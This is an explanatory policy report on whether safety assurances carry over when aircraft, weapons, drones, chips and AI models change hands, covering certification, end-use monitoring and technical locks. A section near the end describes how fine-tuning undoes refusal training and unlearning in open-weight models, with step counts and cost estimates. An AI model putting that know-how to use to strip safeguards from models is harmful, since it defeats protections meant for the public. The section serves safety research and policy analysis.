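Civil aviation shows that much of a safety assurance can pass to a new owner. Before an airliner enters service, the regulator in the country responsible for its design checks the design against safety standards and issues a type certificate. The certificate covers a defined design with stated limits, such as maximum weight and speed. Each aircraft built to that design then gets its own certificate of airworthiness, which in the United States passes to the new owner with the aircraft. When an aircraft moves abroad, the new country's regulator normally issues a new certificate of airworthiness, but it relies heavily on the earlier work instead of repeating the whole test programme.

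This works partly because owners need a regulator's approval for major changes, such as redesigning a wing or replacing flight software. Maintenance records let a buyer check that the aircraft still matches the approved design.

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet common minimum requirements. Agreements between regulators, such as the one between the United States and the EU, set out which findings each side will accept from the other.

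Manufacturers must still report serious faults to their regulator after an aircraft is sold, and the regulator can order everyone who owns that type of aircraft to inspect, repair or ground it. A crash in one country can therefore lead to a repair in another, even if the aircraft there has been resold several times.

Aviation certifies aircraft and their users separately. A type certificate covers only the aircraft's design, so an airline also needs its own operating certificate, and its pilots must qualify on the type of aircraft they fly. By contrast, buyers of an armed drone may receive an assurance about the product and assume that it also covers their crews.

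The system also depends on regulators deserving one another's trust, and it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in 2017 as a change to a design first certified in the 1960s. It had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter this. Other regulators largely accepted the FAA's approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, several of them before the FAA did, and the European regulator did its own review before allowing flights to resume.

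The 737 MAX shows the danger of treating a heavily modified product as an old one with a good record, much as Ariane 5's engineers did with their navigation software. It also shows the value of being able to find every aircraft of a type and take it out of service, which nobody could do with every copy of a downloaded model.

### Which AI systems could have a similar certificate?

A certificate would suit an AI product with one stable version, a narrow purpose and owners who report failures. The table suggests how much of the evidence could pass to a new owner in some of the cases above, if a competent regulator existed.

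| System | Evidence that could carry over | What the new owner would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk model with its weights frozen | Accuracy of that version on well-described groups of patients | Local patients, alert threshold and timing of blood tests |
| Face-matching software | Error rates at stated thresholds and levels of image quality | Its own photographs, gallery size and rules for acting on a match |
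| Target-recognition software on a drone | Results for the tested sensors, landscapes and targets | New terrain, enemy camouflage, crews and rules of engagement |
| Unmodified copy of an open-weight model | Test results for that exact file | Its own task, any filters it adds and every later modification |
| Hosted general-purpose model | Test results for a named version and task | Its own task, and each new version the vendor introduces |

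The hospital model is probably the best candidate. Hospitals can compare its alerts with what later happened to the patients, and they have little reason to hide a fault from other hospitals. But Epic's second sepsis model achieved its accuracy after each site had fine-tuned it, so freezing the weights could make the evidence easier to transfer but the model less accurate. A regulator could approve the fine-tuning method in advance and require each hospital's model to pass a standard test afterwards.

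Face-matching software could also be certified for accuracy, since many police forces use it for much the same task. The certificate wouldn't cover the choice of whom to search for, which is also the main problem with Pegasus and Cellebrite's tools.

Open-weight models have an advantage because a buyer can confirm that a file is identical to the one testers examined, but that assurance ends once the model is fine-tuned. The vendor of a hosted model may replace the tested version with a new one before a customer has finished checking it.

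Military target recognition would be the hardest to certify. Air behaves much the same over every country, but vehicles, clothing and buildings differ, and an enemy will try to fool the software. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep failures secret, since a fault report could show an opponent how to hide a missile launcher or make a decoy. Close allies might share these reports in confidence, but a seller is much less likely to share them with a buyer that could later pass them, or the drone itself, to someone else.

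## Does end-use monitoring find misuse?

Contract terms and retesting duties help only if someone notices when a new owner ignores them. Governments that export weapons use end-use monitoring to try to catch buyers who break their terms. The United States is the largest exporter, and its auditors have examined its checks in unusual detail. According to the auditors, the checks can detect lost weapons but rarely cover how buyers use the weapons they still have.

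### How Golden Sentry works

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs it. A separate State Department programme, Blue Lantern, covers weapons that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers.

The process begins with the buyer's promises. According to *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of DSCA's manual, the buyer agrees to use the weapons only for their intended purpose and not to transfer them without written US consent. The buyer must also protect them about as well as the United States would and let US officials observe how it uses them.

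A military team at the US embassy does most of the checking after delivery. Most equipment gets only routine checks, which the team must make at least once a quarter and usually fits in around other work. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes two of these checks. On one base visit, officials saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance and later filled in a form saying they had found no violation. Elsewhere, an official noticed markings on vehicles that suggested the buyer had given them to a unit the United States had not approved. In December 2025, GAO found that nearly all surplus American arms that go to foreign partners get only routine checks.

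More sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, get enhanced checks. American inspectors normally certify the storage site before delivery, and officials enter each serial number in a database. Once a year, the embassy team inspects the site's security and checks the serial numbers against the database. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

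In a war zone, DSCA can let the buyer count its own weapons and send in the records. It can also order a special visit if intelligence or other sources suggest misuse. But under the manual, staff on these visits must follow the procedures for the weapon's usual category, so a visit prompted by a report of a bombed market might consist largely of finding the remaining bombs and checking their serial numbers.

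The embassy team must immediately report any potential violation to the State Department, DSCA and the regional military command. The State Department investigates, and must tell Congress promptly if a substantial violation may have occurred and immediately if an unauthorised transfer has occurred. A substantial violation can make a country ineligible for more American weapons, although the president can let some sales continue on security grounds.

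### Three types of violation

American law distinguishes violations of purpose, transfer and security. The examples in the table come from GAO's audit.

| Violation | What the buyer does | Example | What a physical check might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Uses a weapon for something the agreement or the law does not allow | An aircraft possibly flown for unauthorised purposes | Usually nothing, since the aircraft is still in its hangar |
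| Transfer | Lets an unapproved person or group have it | An armed group operating American-supplied vehicles | A missing item or unfamiliar markings |
| Security | Fails to protect it as agreed | Fighter jets moved to bases the United States had not approved | A missing lock, a broken seal or a weapon in the wrong place |

State Department officials decided that the aircraft case was not a violation, because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. Similarly, if the second army in the invented desert drone example drops the confirmation step, it would not violate the sale agreement unless the agreement mentions that step. A seller who wants monitoring to protect a safety assurance therefore has to write the operating conditions into the agreement first.

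### What happened to 158 incidents

As of February 2025, DSCA's tracking system listed 158 possible violations, most of them reported since 2019. U.S. embassy teams had detected many of them, 12 had come to light through news and social media, and buyers had reported 15 themselves. By contrast, nearly all of NSO's misuse reports came from outsiders. The embassy teams probably detect more because they visit the equipment, but visits mainly help them find lost or poorly stored items.

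The State Department had closed 105 of the 158 cases. The system had no information about investigators' findings for 43 of these, and for another 30 it did not clearly show the outcome, such as whether a violation had occurred. The remaining 32, about 30% of the closed cases, had a clear finding. Of the 53 open cases, 23 were more than three years old.

GAO looked more closely at 12 incidents and asked for the records, but the State Department could not document any findings or actions for ten of them. While the 12 incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved.

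Other cases suggest that even good leads could go uninvestigated. In 2022, officials learned that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the tracking system. The case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

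Since 2019, the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. One involved poor security, and two involved vehicles that an armed group was operating. None was a purpose violation. The department could not show that it had checked most of the other incidents against the legal test for reporting. GAO doesn't conclude that all of them should have been reported, and some were probably trivial, such as a storeroom with the wrong type of lock. The department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which include written rules for investigating incidents and recording the results.

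In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's checks were not designed to detect the use of weapons for unauthorised purposes. A low number of recorded violations of this kind is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. This is the largest problem, and better records would not solve it. The law requires a programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that buyers comply with limits on use as well as on transfer and security. The Pentagon agreed to evaluate whether Golden Sentry does this, and in September 2024 it was still working with the State Department on a study.

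### Reports of harm to civilians

GAO's *Human Rights* (April 2025) reports that officials from both departments said their monitoring programmes were not meant to check how buyers used weapons. The departments had not investigated any allegations that security forces in Honduras or El Salvador misused Pentagon-supplied equipment between 2017 and 2021, including reports that Honduran military police had killed civilians with American rifles.

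In August 2023, the State Department started a separate process for reports that a foreign force had harmed civilians with American weapons. Staff first assessed whether civilians had probably been harmed and whether an American weapon was probably involved. They then looked for violations of laws or agreements and proposed a response. The department expected each case to take two months.

By 4 April 2025, the department had received 634 reports, most of them from the war between Israel and Hamas. It had closed 54 because civilian harm or American weapons were probably not involved. Another 571 were still at the first stage, including 473 that nobody had begun to assess. Only nine had gone further, and it had completed none within the planned two months.

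Staffing explains much of the delay. Officials estimated that a full investigation took about 100 hours, and the process had the equivalent of five full-time staff in December 2024. If all 571 cases at the first stage had needed full investigations, they would have taken about 57,100 hours. Five people each working 1,800 hours a year would have needed more than six years to clear them, even without new reports. The actual time would be shorter, since many cases would end at the first stage.

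The backlog also understated the number of allegations. Only American officials could submit reports, although they could forward what they read elsewhere. Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, had recorded more than 8,000 incidents in the Israel-Hamas war alone. GAO recommended a way for outsiders' reports to enter the process, but the State Department called the idea impractical.

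The department has since abandoned the process. An update to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) records that in December 2025 officials said no law required the process and that it would lack the resources to work. In January 2026, they added that they still tracked harm to civilians when reviewing arms transfers.

Investigators also needed information from the buyer, so more staff would not have settled every case. In May 2024, the State Department considered it "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its human rights obligations. But it had not reached definite conclusions about specific strikes, and said Israel had not shared complete information.

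### Monitoring during a war

Wars make it difficult even to count weapons. In December 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General published its *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel*. The Dayton Daily News reported that by November 2024, only 44% of the weapons available for inspection had up-to-date checks, down from 69% before the war. Checks on the other 56% were more than 30 days overdue. In Defense News, Noury (2025) instead described the 44% as the share of weapons for which the Pentagon had maintained records. That would be a more serious failure, but the account of overdue checks is more specific and probably more accurate.

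The embassy office blamed staff shortages and the fighting, and The Jerusalem Post added American travel restrictions. These are reasonable explanations for the fall, but almost a third of the checks were already out of date before the war. The newspaper noted that the audit does not treat incomplete monitoring as evidence that Israel misused the weapons, though incomplete monitoring isn't evidence of proper use either. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, a spokesperson for the inspector general had said that the audit would not examine allegations about Israeli strikes in civilian areas. It focused mainly on the risk that an adversary might obtain sensitive technology.

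Monitoring in Ukraine has had more encouraging results. In January 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that American and Ukrainian staff had managed only limited checks of serial numbers, despite special procedures for war zones. The Intercept (2025) reported that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its enhanced checks. More money and staff can therefore improve inventory checks considerably, at least where the buyer has strong reasons to cooperate.

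### Broken promises and European inspections

Canada cancelled export permits for drone cameras only after the drones had been used in a war. The Canadian company L3Harris Wescam made the targeting cameras on many Turkish TB2 drones. Azerbaijan flew TB2s against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Canada suspended the permits that October after public allegations about the cameras. Its investigation concluded that their use in the war broke assurances Türkiye had given, and in April 2021 Canada cancelled 29 permits. This stopped further deliveries under those permits but didn't affect cameras already on Azerbaijan's drones. Inspecting a Turkish warehouse might have shown that the cameras were gone, but not where they were being used.

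Re-export to Sudan is harder to trace because the United Arab Emirates, which is accused of it, denies arming the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. In November 2024, fighters allied with Sudan's army captured a convoy in Darfur and filmed mortar rounds from it. France 24 traced the rounds to a Bulgarian manufacturer and a sale to the Emirates. Bulgaria said it had not approved their re-export to Sudan. In May 2025, Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly passed them on. Investigators in both cases could work from images of physical weapons, but a copied AI model might leave no physical evidence.

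In 2012, Swiss hand grenades turned up in Syria. The United Arab Emirates had bought them years before and promised not to pass them on, but then gave some to Jordan. Switzerland responded by introducing inspections at buyers' premises. Germany began a similar scheme in 2015, mainly for small arms. Buyers agree to inspections before the sale, and German officials later check that the weapons are still there.

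The European schemes rely on occasional visits, while the United States requires yearly inventories of its most sensitive exports. Occasional visits cost less and can still discourage a buyer from reselling weapons, as long as the buyer can't predict which weapons inspectors will ask to see. But neither German nor American inspectors can tell whom soldiers have shot with a rifle by checking that it is still in storage.

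### What the 2026 order changes

On 6 February 2026, President Trump signed an order intended to speed up arms sales and use them to expand American industry. *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026) required the Pentagon to set clear criteria for enhanced checks and three departments to form a group to coordinate their monitoring. It also required the State Department to plan how to reduce the "onerous" process buyers go through to get permission to pass weapons to third parties, while considering risks to sensitive technology.

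DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), which the Pentagon issued in May, requires a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank to sign any request from the armed services for enhanced checks on a type of weapon. The request must address whether losing the weapon would give away a military advantage, compromise secure communications, or put an easily hidden weapon in the hands of attackers.

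There is a reasonable case for concentrating the checks on more sensitive equipment. Embassy teams already struggle to finish them, and counting less sensitive equipment takes time away from checking missiles. A simpler approval process could also help an ally pass old equipment to another ally quickly. The order's stated aims include better information sharing and less diversion, so calling it a removal of controls is too simple.

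The main objection is that none of the criteria concerns how the buyer will use the weapon. Target-recognition software might qualify for enhanced checks because an adversary could learn from it, but not because its buyer planned to use it untested over towns. The order also requires the departments to publish figures on how quickly they process sales and export licences, but not on violations or investigations. Officials will therefore face more public pressure to approve sales quickly than to find out what happened afterwards. Making transfers to third parties easier is also risky because the approval process lets the United States examine a new user before the weapon changes hands.

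### What monitoring would an AI system need?

Serial numbers work for monitoring missiles because a missile can only be in one place, and tampering with it often leaves physical traces. But an army can change a drone's software without changing its hardware, or copy the software and keep the original. The table compares what three tools could detect if they worked as intended.

| What the buyer does | Serial-number count | Software fingerprint | Usage log |
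|---|---|---|---|
| Sells one drone | Yes | No | Perhaps, if its records stop |
| Copies the software onto other drones | No | No | No, unless the copies keep logs too |
| Retrains the recognition software | No | Yes | Perhaps, if the pattern of alerts changes |
| Lowers the confidence threshold | No | Only if it covers the settings | Yes |
| Lets operators approve targets without looking | No | No | Probably, from the approval times |

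A cryptographic hash, or software fingerprint, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a completely different hash. An inspector could compare the hash of the model on a drone with the hash of the version that testers examined, without seeing the weights. The inspector would need a trustworthy way to read the file, because altered software could display the expected hash.

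Buyers have good reasons to dislike this. They would have to let a foreign official connect equipment to a military computer, and they might need to retrain the software quickly when an enemy changed its camouflage. A different fingerprint also doesn't show that a change was harmful. For example, Epic's hospital customers fine-tuned its second sepsis model and got accurate results. A fairer rule would let buyers modify the software if they registered the new fingerprint with their own test results.

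A usage log could record the software version, the threshold, each proposed target, and how long the operator took to accept or reject it. This would help to detect changes in procedure, which a fingerprint can't. In the desert-drone example, operators rejected at least 18 of every 1,000 proposed targets, because they caught 18 of the 20 mistakes. If the second army's operators were equally careful and the software made mistakes just as often, the chance of seeing no rejections among 250 proposals would be:

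(1 − 0.018)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

A log with 250 approvals and no rejections would therefore be good evidence that something had changed. The evidence would be even stronger if the flights were over a town, where the software would probably make more mistakes. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so the evidence would be weaker if the log covered only a few long flights over the same street.

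Logs are also the record that an army would least want to share. They could reveal where it operates, what its sensors can see and which targets it cares about, and prosecutors might use them in a war crimes case. The seller might pass them to a rival. One compromise would be for the buyer to keep sealed logs and open only those for days that an inspector picks at random. If the buyer breaks the rules on a share f of days and the inspector checks n days, then:

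chance of finding at least one violation ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If violations occur on 5% of days, checking 59 days gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the logs make each violation recognisable. The army would keep the other 306 days of the year secret. It might still refuse, and it could switch off the logging before an attack it wanted to hide. The old method of counting weapons can help detect such gaps. If an army has used 40 missiles but its logs show only 30 launches, the inspector knows that some records are missing.

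Even a complete log can't show that the software or its operator was wrong about a target. It may record a truck full of fighters when the people on board were farmers. Only survivors, soldiers, doctors or investigators may know about the error, so the monitoring scheme would also need incident reports from outside the buyer's chain of command. It would need enough staff to read them, which the State Department's process lacked. The reports and logs would be most useful together, since an inspector could use the date of a reported death to choose which log to open.

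Buyers resist reporting incidents because a report could embarrass them, help an enemy exploit a weakness or lead the seller to suspend deliveries. Some do report problems, as the 15 cases in DSCA's system show, but those cases concerned losses, storage and modifications. A seller could encourage reporting by promising not to suspend deliveries over a mistake the buyer reports promptly, while keeping the right to suspend them if the buyer conceals one. This promise would help sellers learn about accidents, but not about deliberate attacks on civilians.

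## Can technical locks keep safeguards in place after a sale?

Unlike inspections of an army's weapons or logs, a technical lock doesn't need the buyer's cooperation, because the limit is built into the product or a service the product needs. NSO's spyware system, for example, checked a phone's country before infecting it. Whether a lock still works after a sale depends mostly on who controls the part that enforces it.

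### Where the control sits

With hosted access, the vendor can block a request or close an account, and the customer has no copy to resell. But the product stops working when the connection fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly hosted version in which the customer's device runs some layers of the model and the vendor's server runs the rest. The two must exchange data for every piece of text the model produces, which slows the model down. Researchers don't yet know how hard it would be for a customer to reconstruct the missing layers.

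A remote licence lets the product run on the buyer's own equipment, but only while the vendor approves. For example, a device might need a new code every month or work only if its number is on the vendor's list. The vendor may also be able to send a command that disables the product. Cellebrite's contract allowed this, but a tool that works offline may never receive the command.

Some limits run entirely on the device, such as software that stops a drone from entering a marked zone. They need no connection and apply to every owner. But the owner has the device, and may have the engineers and time to find a way around them.

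Protected hardware keeps a model's weights encrypted except inside a secure part of a chip, which decrypts them only for approved software. A vendor could use it to ensure that a drone runs the version testers examined, and that nobody copies or retrains that version. Casper and colleagues doubt that tying a model to secure hardware would help outside niche uses, because smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised equipment. That is less of an obstacle for a drone, which comes with its own chips. Cryptographers can also run a model without decrypting it, but in practice only if it has at most tens of millions of weights, and even a small language model has billions.

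The remaining option is to train the model to resist changes. This resistance transfers with the weights, but whoever receives the weights also gets everything needed to retrain them.

| Type of lock | What it can enforce | After resale | Without a connection | If the owner has full physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Who has an account, and which recognisable requests to block | Survives, since the new user needs an account | The product stops | Survives, since the model is elsewhere |
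| Remote licence or disabling | Which devices work, for how long and with which functions | Survives if the vendor learns of the resale | The product stops or escapes control, depending on its design | Weakens, unless the product needs the vendor's service |
| Limit in the device | Place, speed or type of ammunition | Survives | Survives | Weakens with time and skill |
| Protected hardware | Which version runs, and no copying or retraining | Stays with the hardware | Survives | Harder to alter, but not impossible |
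| Resistance trained into the model | What the model knows or will readily do | Survives in unmodified copies | Survives | Lasts until someone retrains the model enough |

### Starlink's approved terminals

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows that a lock can still work after an unauthorised resale. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Russian forces acquired Starlink terminals through parallel imports, which bypass the maker's own sales channels. Evidence of this emerged as early as 2024. The Russians mounted some terminals on attack drones, which operators could then steer in real time over long distances. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Countering russian drones*, these drones are hard to intercept because they fly low and resist electronic warfare.

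By 31 January 2026, Ukraine had introduced a speed limit that cut the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 km/h. Ukraine and SpaceX then drew up a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through a military system, while civilians had to take an identity document to a public service centre. On 5 February, SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine.

The Polish research centre OSW (2026) found that the cut-off contributed to worse communications in Russian units. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said it caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces. In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) agreed that the loss hurt Russian troops but thought they could replace the service.

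Legitimate users also lost their connection until they registered. In *How to complete Starlink verification*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine told them to allow up to 48 hours. Queues formed early in the morning at service centres, most of which were on backup power because of Russian strikes on the grid.

The lock worked because a terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites. SpaceX also had a partner that could identify the legitimate terminals. A drone's maker may have no such partner if the drone has passed through two armies.

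### Limits inside rocket launchers and drones

In December 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine. According to Business Insider's *The US secretly put limitations on its HIMARS rocket launchers* (2022), American officials said the launchers could no longer fire long-range ammunition, including ATACMS missiles. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* explains that Washington feared Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia. Defence officials would not tell Task & Purpose, a military news site, whether they had altered the launchers.

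The reported lock needed no connection and would have survived a resale. But the United States had not yet given Ukraine any ATACMS, so the lock would have mattered only if Ukraine had obtained the missiles elsewhere. Ukraine first fired ATACMS in October 2023. If the report was right, someone had removed the lock from the launchers Ukraine used, or those launchers never had it.

The lock also restricted which missiles could be fired, but not where they could land. According to DW, the rockets Ukraine had could fly about 80 km, compared with up to 300 km for ATACMS. An 80 km rocket fired from 20 km inside Ukraine can still reach 60 km into Russia. In June 2024, missiles fired from Ukraine destroyed an air defence battery in Russia's Belgorod region. The Conversation reports that observers assumed a HIMARS had fired them, because Ukraine's own missile systems lacked the range.

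A vendor can also remove a lock that a buyer or the public relies on. For about a decade, software in many drones made by the Chinese company DJI stopped them from flying near airports and other sensitive sites unless the owner obtained permission. In January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI said pilots should be responsible for where they fly. American regulators had never required the blocks. An update to the app that pilots use extended the change to drones DJI had already sold. An airport that had counted on the blocks lost some protection, although nobody had resold or modified a drone.

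### Location checks for AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips, but smugglers have moved some of them through third countries. A location check could help to reveal this. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

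maximum distance ≈ 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 km away and therefore not in China. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away, so a late reply doesn't prove that someone has moved it. Each region would need a nearby server.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, called for location checks on restricted chips. In December 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that customers could choose to install and that could estimate a chip's location, starting with its Blackwell chips. Voluntary checks can reassure regulators about honest customers, but a smuggler has no reason to install the software. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer in another country can rent its computing power over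 the internet.

### Why a place is easier to enforce than a lawful target

A rule against using a device in a particular region is simple for software to apply. The device measures its position and compares it with a boundary that the seller and buyer agreed on in advance. The result doesn't depend on who is there, and testers can check the lock by trying points on both sides of the boundary.

The condition "only against lawful targets" depends on facts that no sensor measures directly. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier in uniform may be trying to surrender. Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plans, and competent lawyers may disagree about whether the harm is excessive. Testers would therefore often have no agreed answer to check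 the software's decision against.

Sellers lock something they can measure that roughly matches the use they want to prevent, so a lock can miss some of those uses and block others the seller would allow. The reported HIMARS lock restricted the type of missile but still let Ukraine hit Russian territory with shorter-range rockets. Starlink's speed limit cut off fast-moving Russian drones but would also have cut off fast Ukrainian ones.

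Locks can still enforce many of the operating conditions behind a safety assurance. In the desert-drone example, the software could block the release of a weapon unless it is daylight, the drone is inside the tested area and running the tested software version, and someone has pressed a button. It couldn't ensure that this person had looked carefully at the screen. In Burkina Faso, a lock could in principle have blocked strikes on the weekly market at Bouro, because its location was known. It could have protected the funeral at Bidi only if someone had entered the location in time. The obvious source for a list of protected places would have been the government whose military carried out the strikes.

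### Safeguards trained into open-weight models

Developers have tried three main ways to keep a downloadable model from helping with dangerous tasks. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can undo it. Unlearning tries to remove or scramble the knowledge after the model has learned it. Data filtering keeps hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns from it.

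Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which retraining recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. It adds that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also bring knowledge back, so a buyer could undo the safeguard by accident.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning and refusals last longer with a method called TAR. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes it. After each simulated attack, they adjusted the original weights to reduce:

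(a × the attacker's success after fine-tuning) + (b × the loss of ordinary ability)

The constants a and b set how much each part matters. Without the second part, the easiest solution would be to ruin the model.

Early attempts at TAR show how a defence can look better than it is. When TAR's developers trained the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors were large for the first few steps and then fell quickly. Rewarding the model for remaining uncertain instead worked throughout the simulated attack. The developers then tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But in TamperBench, the TAR model had lost much of its general ability.

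*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which was about 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a second AI model, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

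The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, outperforming methods applied after training by more than ten times. Harmless fine-tuning also left the filtered models' knowledge of these threats unchanged, but it quickly undid a competing method that scrambles how a model processes the topic internally. Filtering could therefore protect owners like the law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts.

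Filtering is useful only for some risks and some systems. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user gives it, although a user who already has that information may gain little from the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simple tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report*. Filtering also can't make target-recognition or face-matching software safe to resell, because the first buyer paid for the same ability that a new owner might misuse.

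### How much retraining can these defences withstand?

Developers' tests of their own defences tend to give more favourable results than outside tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test the best defences applied after training, they find that these resist only several hundred steps.

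These figures use different units. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a batch of examples. With batches of 16, as in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, 5,000 examples take about 310 steps, which is close to what outsiders found. But 50,000 examples take more than 3,000 steps, so a large gap remains for the boldest claims. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, which may make the gap look wider than it is.

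The filtering result also comes from the method's own developers, and O'Brien and Casper helped write the review that praises it. A different team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, got less encouraging results. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that analyse proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger ones. But retraining restored the lost performance, and the computing for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, cost only $47 to $79.

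Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step retraining runs would cost about $50. At that rate, 500 steps would cost $2.50, so a twentyfold increase in resistance, though impressive in a laboratory, adds less than $50 to the cost. For a model with a hundred times as many weights, the same training would cost roughly a hundred times as much, but $5,000 would still not deter a government or a well-funded criminal group.

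Removing safeguards through further training takes suitable data and the skill to use them, as well as computing power. Maiwald and colleagues assume the data are available but acknowledge that some people lack the skill. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. For many hazards, access to data may matter more than the number of training steps.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, strengthened filtering. They removed medical documents from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents to worsen the model's medical predictions. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model protected by filtering alone. The advantage over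 filtering alone grew from about 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

Retraining was still very cheap. By the standard approximation, 2.09 million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations in a model of this size, which would cost roughly four cents at Maiwald and colleagues' rate. The growing advantage is promising, but nobody yet knows whether it would continue in models hundreds of times larger.

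*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that removing information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. In one constructed example, a model that never saw the excluded data learns the missing information in a single training step. To guarantee slow relearning, a developer must also show how the model behaves during retraining.

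Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make this burdensome. A developer could then use tests by outsiders to state in a safety assurance roughly how much money, data and skill it would take to undo the safeguards.

### The foreign off switch

Buyers worry about what a seller could do with a lock, and Ukraine has experienced this. Its forces use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, for communications and drones. On 14 October 2026, SpaceX limited military terminals to 100 mph (about 160 km/h), which disrupted several missions, according to NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026). A speed limit in February had helped to protect Ukraine from Russian drones, but the October limit hampered the drones that Ukraine used to intercept them.

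It is still unclear who gave the order. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites unnamed sources for the claim in its title. *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (Meduza, 2026) adds that one senior official said the order did not come from President Trump, while other sources denied that the administration was involved. SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, said the American authorities own and control Starshield.

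Ukrainian media reported that the service had fully resumed the next day. But *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) dated the end of the speed limits to 24 October, so the first reports may have been premature. By 12 November, President Zelenskyy was telling European leaders about further restrictions, according to *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access* (Jewett, 2026). *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (SatNews, 2026) described these as new speed limits on drones.

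Even without locks, Ukraine would depend on the United States for ammunition and spare parts. But an army can store spare parts and has time to look for another supplier when deliveries stop, whereas the October limit disrupted missions on the day it began.

Locks can also fail by accident. Suppose a lock wrongly blocks one permitted launch in every 1,000. Over 500 launches, the chance of at least one wrongful block is:

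1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A soldier under attack may care more about whether the weapon launches than about the seller's policy. The seller would have to weigh the risk of blocking a launch the soldier needs against the number of wrongful attacks the lock prevents, and that number is harder to measure.

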